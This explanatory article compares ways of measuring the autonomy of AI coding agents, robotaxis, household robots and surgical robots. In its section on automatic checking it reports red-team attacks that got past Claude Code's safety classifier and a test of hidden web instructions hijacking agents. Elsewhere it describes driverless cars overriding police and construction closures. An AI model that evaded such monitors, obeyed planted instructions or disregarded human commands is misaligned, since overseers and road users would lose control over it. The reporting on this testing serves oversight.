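| | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Bank D | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

At bank C, software collects the records and estimates the risk, and an officer makes the decision. At bank D, officers collect the records and estimate the risk by hand, and software then approves or refuses the loan without further human input. The average is the same, but only bank C's customers have their cases decided by a person.

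Grading autonomy by level also suggests that more autonomy is better. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues described an experiment in which people worked with a software agent to deliver coloured blocks. Giving the agent more autonomy could make the team perform worse, because its human partner found it harder to understand. The same year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military abandon its debate over levels of autonomy.

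The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that machines can gain autonomy without people losing control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he plots automation and human control on separate axes. A phone camera scores highly on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. An airbag is highly automated and leaves people no control, which is reasonable because nobody could react in time.

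The camera easily combines high automation with high human control because the person and the machine control different things. Pilots and MCAS both controlled the stabiliser, so when their commands conflicted, one had to override the other. A designer can still let the person override the machine, as the engineers of Auto GCAS did. But when both control the same function, the design needs a rule for whose command takes priority, and neither of Shneiderman's axes provides one.

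These are good reasons for engineers to describe a system function by function, but regulators and buyers still need something simpler. A driver on a motorway has to know whether she may look away from the road. She can learn this from whether the car is Level 2 or Level 3, but not from a profile of 30 functions. A grade works well when it settles one person's duty in this way, but misleads when used for other purposes, such as ranking cars by safety. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would have the same limits. A company could use them to learn when an agent should ask for help, but would still have to find out how much damage the agent could do between requests.

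## Measuring the autonomy of software agents in use

A certificate stating that an agent asks before doing anything consequential describes how its developer designed it. It doesn't show how long the agent works between questions, how well it would do without them, or whether its users have switched them off. Researchers test what an agent can do alone, read its code to see what it may do without asking, or record what happens when people use it. These methods can give very different results for the same agent, because it may be allowed to do far less than it can, and its users may give it less freedom than its code allows.

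### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what agents can do when nobody helps them. It reports the result as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for some tasks without reliable times.
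2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

t = human time for the task
h = the 50% time horizon
k = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

If h is 12 hours and k is 0.77, the agent should succeed at 95% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 26% of 48-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only two hours.

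Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives four minutes for GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often guesses. The model also solved so many of the tasks that its failures reveal little about where the curve should cross 50%.

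In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's horizon as 16 hours or more and gives the doubling time on METR's current trend as about 129 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

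A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task might take one of them two or three hours. A system can also run for a long time and have a short horizon. A thermostat runs all winter, but a person could do any one of its jobs in seconds. Similarly, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

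The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who knows the code might need much less than 12 hours. METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. He therefore thinks we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers.

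Testing two models on the same tasks can show that one is much better than the other, but the size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

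Time horizons measure capability, but they matter for autonomy because they help users judge how much work to hand over to an agent. A 99% horizon would be more useful for this than a 50% horizon, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### Reading the code

An agent's permissions are partly visible in its code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents from their code without running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during the test. They worked with AutoGen, free software for building agents from language models.

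The scale has five attributes, each rated as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact, meaning what the agent can do and where. The other three concern oversight, meaning how well people can direct and monitor the agent.

For example, suppose a shopkeeper has an AutoGen agent that reads invoices, looks up exchange rates online and prepares a file of payments. One part of it extracts the amounts and another checks them. Its settings would score as follows:

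| Attribute | Setting in the shop's agent | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | It can write and run its own code | Higher |
| Environment | It runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, but has a web browser | Middle |
| Orchestration | Its two parts can exchange up to 20 rounds of messages | Middle |
| Human in the loop | It consults the shopkeeper only about when to stop | Middle |
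| Observability | It keeps a log but has no display for the shopkeeper | Middle |

If she changes the fourth setting to "never", the agent stops consulting her and that score rises to "higher". A reviewer could find the change in one line of code before the agent handles any invoices.

But the code doesn't show whether the shopkeeper understands the questions or reads the log. The container may also protect her less than its score suggests. If the agent can send instructions to her bank over the internet, it can empty her account without touching the rest of her computer. Cihon and colleagues found such connections to other systems hard to score consistently.

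Even the setting "always", which scores lowest for autonomy, is ambiguous. An AutoGen agent with this setting asks for input after every step, but its developer can give it an automatic reply that lets it continue if nobody answers after a delay. The person then has a limited time to object, which makes them a human on the loop.

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. Eight got the highest score for actions. Seven got the highest score for the human in the loop, meaning these seven never consulted the user. The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which AutoGen's standard settings don't reveal.

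Most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, though Composio consistently let agents run code outside the protective container. The sample is small, but it suggests that whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence over agents' autonomy.

### What Claude Code's users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of people working with Anthropic's models. The records showed whole sessions for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For agents that other companies had built on the models, they showed only separate tool calls, such as running code or sending a message.

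Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this fall may have happened because the number of users doubled, which made sessions more varied, and because people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

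The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that it came partly from heavy users trusting the agent with more, as well as from better models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, far longer than these turns, so Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is human time and the other is running time. An agent also fails half the time at its 50% horizon, so a user who stops it well before that point may be judging its abilities correctly.

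Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy. Anthropic's fast mode generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes. The agent would do just as much without help but appear less autonomous.

Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they used it in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop.

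This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They may also do harder work, which needs more correction. Interruptions don't always reflect good oversight, either. In 32% of cases users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, but in 17% they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. As with approval rates, the figures don't show how many turns somebody should have interrupted but didn't.

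The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where approving each step takes longer.

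These percentages could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, those reporting no human involvement were nearly always right, but those reporting human involvement were sometimes wrong, so the true share of calls with visible human involvement is probably below 73%. But Anthropic can't see what happens to an agent's output afterward. An agent that seems to write to customers unsupervised may only be saving drafts that an employee reads before sending.

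Claude couldn't distinguish real work from tests, and many of the riskiest calls were probably security exercises. The records cover only Anthropic's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Counting calls also gives busy agents more weight. Suppose one unsupervised agent makes 900 calls, while 100 supervised agents make one call each. Humans then supervise only 10% of calls but 99% of agents.

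### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its researchers use agents. It estimated that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents managing 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

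These figures measure task length, as METR's do, and come from records of real work, as Anthropic's do. If the two groups of tasks took people about three and six hours, a curve like METR's would put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's results greatly exaggerate the length of tasks that agents can handle in practice.

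The gap is real, but the two methods differ in how tasks are chosen as well as in realism. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate understates progress if they delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which jobs suit an agent. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

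By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At peak times, two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at once. Anthropic's measure of turn length doesn't capture this kind of autonomy. If four agents each asked for approval every two minutes, their user would have to answer a request every 30 seconds.

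### Automatic checking becomes the default

Anthropic changed Claude Code partly because of that burden. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that, by default, the agent used to ask before every file change and every command it ran on the computer. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) presents the company's argument that such oversight becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

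From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans used automatic checking unless the user had already chosen another default. A separate classifier reviews each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps.

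The human is therefore still available, but mainly to handle exceptions. Anthropic based its case for the change partly on the experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Apollo designed these attacks to get through, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use.

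The change affects the measures very differently:

| Measure | Effect of automatic checking |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | None, because nobody approves the agent's steps in METR's tests anyway |
| Cihon and colleagues' scale, applied to Claude Code | The human-in-the-loop score rises, and no attribute gives credit for the classifier |
| Turn length | Probably longer, because users can leave the agent to work on bigger jobs |
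| Share of sessions with automatic approval | Jumps, and no longer shows how much trust a user has built up |
| Interruptions | Harder to compare with earlier figures, because new users now start out watching instead of approving |
| Human involvement in other companies' agents | Little direct effect, because those companies design their own approval steps |

Half of these measures would probably show that Claude Code gained autonomy in August, but not every user lost control. Before automatic checking became the default, 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Some users had also written rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code, and automatic checking suspends those rules. The new default gives the agent more authority if the user used to approve each command carefully, and less if the user used to bypass the checks and accepts the new mode.

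OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a test of whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic checking, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the comparison may be out of date. Two agents that both check automatically would still get the same score for human involvement, even if one agent's checks were better.

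### The lack of a standard measure

*Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey of evaluation methods by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent, reports that the field has no standard definition of an agent and no standard set of measures for one. Lassiter and Bent list formulas for some properties, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. For autonomy, they mostly found scales whose levels are described in words. These scales grade different things, such as how much of the work the agent does, what role it plays, or what role is left to the user. They also note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

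Among the few formulas that bear on autonomy are two for human intervention, which the survey lists under safety:

```
intervention rate      = tasks with at least one intervention / all tasks
interventions per step = all interventions / all steps
```

They can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each do ten tasks:

| | Steps per task | Interventions | Intervention rate | Interventions per step |
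|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | One in every task | 100% | 1% |
| Agent B | 5 | One in each of five tasks | 50% | 10% |

Agent B needs help with fewer tasks, but agent A does far more work between interventions. A user might prefer B for short errands but would probably prefer A for long jobs.

Companies also differ in how they define a turn. Anthropic counts a turn as over when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses Claude Code records from outside Anthropic, defines a turn as the interactions between one human input and the next. If a click on "approve" counts as input, a 40-minute turn by Anthropic's definition could be dozens of short turns by Jellyfish's.

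The survey's definition of an intervention includes manual approval as well as reversing or correcting what an agent did. Clicking "approve" on a harmless command therefore counts the same as stopping the agent from deleting a database. A developer could sharply reduce its agent's intervention rate by replacing approval prompts with an automatic check, even if the agent ran exactly the same commands.

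## Measuring the autonomy of cars and robots

A coding agent's log shows who approved each command, but someone watching a driverless car or household robot sees only how it moves. To judge the machine's autonomy, an evaluator has to find out who steers it, who has to watch it, who helps when it gets stuck, and under what conditions it works. A car's SAE level reveals little about any help it gets from remote staff.

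### Three explanations for the same video

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a parked delivery van, waits 20 seconds and then pulls out around it. The software may have predicted by itself that the van would stay there. It may instead have sent camera images to an office, where an employee suggested a path around the van. Or an employee may have steered the car remotely. A video taken from the pavement would look the same in all three cases.

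In teleoperation, a person steers the machine from a distance, while in remote assistance that person gives advice or answers a question and the machine still steers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. The person recommends and the machine decides, which reverses the usual roles in decision support.

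An evaluator could tell remote assistance from teleoperation by cutting the connection while the car is halfway around a van. Under remote assistance, the car's own software is already driving and can finish the manoeuvre or stop, whereas under teleoperation nobody is steering until the software takes over.

Delay also matters more for teleoperation. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between its cars and its staff in the Philippines, during which a car at 65 mph covers 24 feet. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and worries that outdated advice could be dangerous too. Waymo says its cars avoid collisions without help and check each suggestion against current conditions.

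That deals with a cyclist who rides into the suggested path. But when the software requests advice because it can't judge a situation, it has no good way to catch a wrong answer. Markey's office points to a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. Tesla sells its car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays in charge. Tesla also runs robotaxis, which it describes as Level 4. They include the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the Cybercab has carried the public in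 Austin since September and in Dallas since November 19.

| | Waymo | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla's driverless robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | The car | The car, until the driver takes over | The car, or in rare cases a remote employee |
| Who must watch | Nobody | The driver, constantly | Nobody in the car |
| Who helps when it is stuck | Remote staff, who advise | The driver | Remote staff, who advise or steer |
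| Where it works | City streets in 15 metropolitan areas | Most roads | Parts of six cities in Texas and Florida |

Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that Tesla keeps its driverless cars at low speeds and off freeways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still need a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

The companies differ most in what their remote staff may do. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, its staff can take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

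Tesla's remote drivers have had at least five collisions, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. They hit a parked SUV, a dumpster, a tree stump, a metal fence and a construction barrier. The four known speeds were all 9 mph or less. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), the pseudonymous critic Motorhead argues that these remote takeovers cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 autonomy.

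I don't think employees moving stuck cars refutes the claim that the service is driverless. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, and an employee who then moves it out of an alley is doing much the same job as a tow truck driver. But "driverless" would be a poor description if employees had to do this on every other trip. Tesla doesn't publish how often they do it.

Fleet size is a poor guide to how much driving a fleet does alone. On November 17, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But Tesla's robotaxis took nine months to drive 3.1 million miles with no employee on board, whereas Waymo's cars were already driving over 4 million miles a week in February.

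### Counting how often people step in

For years, the usual measure of a self-driving car was its number of disengagements, the times when the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and newspapers used the reports to rank the companies.

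In 2019, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200 miles. The Chinese company Baidu reported six in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050. Six events are too few to rank Baidu ahead of Waymo, because a car with a true rate anywhere between one per 8,300 miles and one per 49,000 could plausibly have produced them by chance.

Even with more miles driven, comparing companies by their takeover counts wouldn't be fair. One company may test on busy city streets at night and another on quiet suburban roads. Cautious companies tell their test drivers to take over early, which raises the count. Companies also have some discretion in deciding which takeovers were necessary for safety. A car with nobody at the wheel can't hand control to a driver. Tesla's customers often take over from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but these events never appeared in the reports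 because California doesn't treat a Level 2 system as an autonomous vehicle.

The obvious replacement is how often driverless cars get help from remote staff. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure, and all refused. One of them, May Mobility, said such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading" because companies don't measure them in a standard way.

A company can truthfully count the same remote help in several ways. Suppose a fleet's software sends 100 requests for help in 1,000 miles. It resolves 90 of them before anyone answers, and 4 of the 10 answers it receives change the car's path. The company could report 100, 10 or 4. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent responds. Companies could avoid the confusion by publishing all three numbers.

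The number of remote staff puts a rough limit on how often they can answer the cars' requests for help. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February for its 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour an agent works (Waymo, 2026). If an answer takes 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could give 120 an hour, or one every 3 miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, but we can't tell from staffing whether it is one answer every 10 miles or every 1,000. Staffing does rule out people secretly driving the cars, because there are far more moving cars than agents.

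### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes much more about crashes. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles on the same kinds of streets, so its rate is 82% lower. Its cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

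The human crash rate depends on several adjustments. Waymo starts with police records and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then adds unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this last step, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%.

Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. Only 22% were serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police, so comparing the raw reports with police records would make these cars look more than four times as dangerous as they were. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer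 crashes that serious than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small.

The IIHS study makes it hard to argue that nobody knows whether a Waymo trip on city streets is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the transport researcher David Zipper's view that nobody yet knew this about robotaxis. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo had disclosed its driverless mileage.

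Tesla has since published its own injury count. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that, by this count, Tesla's robotaxis injured nobody between January 22 and October 18. The count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made contact first, whereas Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Tesla's figure therefore leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital.

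Even with identical definitions, 3.1 million miles would be too few to compare the companies. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average about two injury crashes over that distance, and would have a one-in-eight chance of having none.

A crash rate also measures safety more than autonomy. A flawlessly teleoperated car would have no crashes, and an attentive owner prevents some of the crashes that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would otherwise cause. Waymo's figures show that its cars and remote staff are safe together, but not how much the staff contribute.

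### California's freeway ban

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where its cars have had their most serious recent trouble. The company began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled its entire fleet of 3,871 cars and updated the software. It began returning to freeways in July.

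On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so crews could clear debris. A Waymo passed the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles to keep it back.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo pointed out that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. But the ban concerned what could happen to road workers if the incidents continued, and a good record on city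 streets can't settle that. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that the state wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

### Whose command must a driverless car recognise?

A Waymo passenger chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but many other people are entitled to command it. Police officers, firefighters, school crossing guards and road workers can order traffic to stop, and a row of cones is a standing command from whoever closed the lane. Human drivers recognise these commands from uniforms, gestures and context.

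In its recall filing, Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars had entered construction zones. The cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the first case, the car missed a command, and better detection would fix the problem. In the second, the car overrode the command on purpose, at least in the sense that its software weighed the closure and ranked another hazard higher, so better detection wouldn't help.

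The incident with the patrol cars is harder to classify, because a video can't show whether the software treated the cars as police or as slow traffic. Either way, the officers' command took effect only because they physically enforced it. The officers had no communication with Waymo during the incident. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* describes an earlier case in Los Angeles, in which a Waymo drove through a police standoff while officers had their guns drawn.

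A car can also obey people who have no authority over it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Designing cars to be more responsive to cones and hand signals could make such pranks easier.

Until recently, California police also had no one to ticket when one of these driverless cars broke the law. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let officers cite the company. This gives the operator a reason to make its cars recognise police commands, though officers can cite it only after a car has failed to do so.

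### Humanoid robots in the home

A two-legged robot loading a dishwasher may be under a person's remote control, though people who see it tend to assume that it decides how to do the task. The Norwegian-American company 1X was fairly open about using remote control when it began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 each. NEO was meant to do simple chores by itself. For chores it hadn't learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would control it using a virtual-reality headset.

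When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO that autumn, an employee teleoperated it for every chore she saw. Loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. Her test is weak evidence of how NEO performs now, because 1X planned to train the software on recordings of such sessions. A buyer would need to know how the employees' share of the work has changed since.

Teleoperation in the home also raises a privacy concern, because the employee controlling the robot sees the home through its cameras. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session, and could blur people in the video and mark rooms as off limits.

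Tesla has been less consistent about disclosing when people are remotely operating its humanoid robot, Optimus. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed what looked like an operator's hand at the edge of the frame, and Musk added that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests with considerable help from remote operators, which some guests learned only by asking.

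When a robot folds a shirt under human control, the demonstration shows that its hands are good enough for the job, but not that its software can fold a shirt on its own.

Makers have a lot of freedom in choosing how to measure autonomy. Suppose a robot does ten chores in an hour, and in nine of them an operator takes over for 20 seconds to grasp a slippery glass or free a stuck drawer. The operator was in control for only three minutes, so the maker could call the robot 95% autonomous, even though it finished only one of the ten chores without help.

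### Surgical robots

Teleoperation is no secret in surgery. The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, has instruments that follow the hands of a surgeon sitting at a console, usually in the same room. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in *Medical Robotics* (2017):

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Guides or steadies the surgeon, who stays in control |
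| 2 | Performs a particular task, such as a row of stitches, when the surgeon starts it |
| 3 | Proposes ways to do a task, then carries out the one the surgeon selects or approves |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation without a human |

Audrey Lee and colleagues applied this scale in *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots* (2024) to 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They rated 86% at level 1, 6% at level 3, and none higher.

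Research robots have gone further. *SRT-H* (2025), by Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, describes a robot that learned from videos of surgeons to clip and cut a gallbladder's duct and artery, a 17-step procedure. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon. The organs were not in living animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

A robot with a low level of autonomy can still overrule the surgeon. Some knee-replacement robots hold the saw together with the surgeon and resist when it leaves the planned area, which can stop a cut the surgeon is trying to make. These robots are level 1 under Yang and colleagues' definitions. MCAS likewise had little autonomy on some scales and still overrode the pilots. The surgeon, however, approves the boundary before the operation and knows why the saw is resisting.

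### Names that promise too much

Few buyers look up a car's SAE level, so the name of its driving system may be the only description of its autonomy they remember. California's DMV brought a case against Tesla for calling Level 2 systems "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021, Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

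An administrative judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and found Tesla's naming misleading. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that it followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted the findings in December but softened the penalties. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot".

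Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Pilots learn the limits of an aircraft's autopilot in training, while most car buyers have only the name and a manual. This difference weakens the argument, often made by Tesla's defenders, that "Autopilot" is accurate because pilots have to supervise theirs too. The new name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is better, but it still relies on the word in brackets to correct the impression that the car fully drives itself. It may become more confusing now that the Cybercab runs without a supervisor on software that Tesla also calls Full Self-Driving.

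### Five questions for a claim of autonomy

In its letter to Markey in March 2026, Tesla wrote that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. A few questions are enough to test such a claim:

| Question | Answer for Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|
| Who can steer besides the machine? | Remote employees, at up to 10 mph |
| Who has had to watch it? | An employee in the car at first; Tesla's count of driverless miles starts on January 22, 2026 |
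| How often does a person help? | Tesla doesn't publish this |
| Where does it work, and how fast? | In parts of six cities, at low speeds and off freeways |
| What do the published results leave out? | Injuries in crashes where another vehicle made contact first |

The second answer contradicts Tesla's claim for the first seven months, when Tesla staff rode along to supervise. Whether the claim has been true since then depends mostly on the third answer.

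## Robots in fiction compared with real ones

Most people who watch a driverless car edge around a parked van have met far more robots in stories than on the road. The best-known rules for fictional robots come from a story about a mining station on Mercury. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, set out three laws that manufacturers build into every robot's brain:

1. **First Law:** a robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
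2. **Second Law:** it must obey humans, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. **Third Law:** it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

The Second Law has a large exception, though people tend to remember the law as a rule of obedience. A robot must disobey if it is ordered to hurt someone or if obeying would leave someone in danger. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls this an explicit ability to disobey. He reads the stories as thought experiments about an engineering design, in which Asimov kept finding new ways for simple rules to go wrong.

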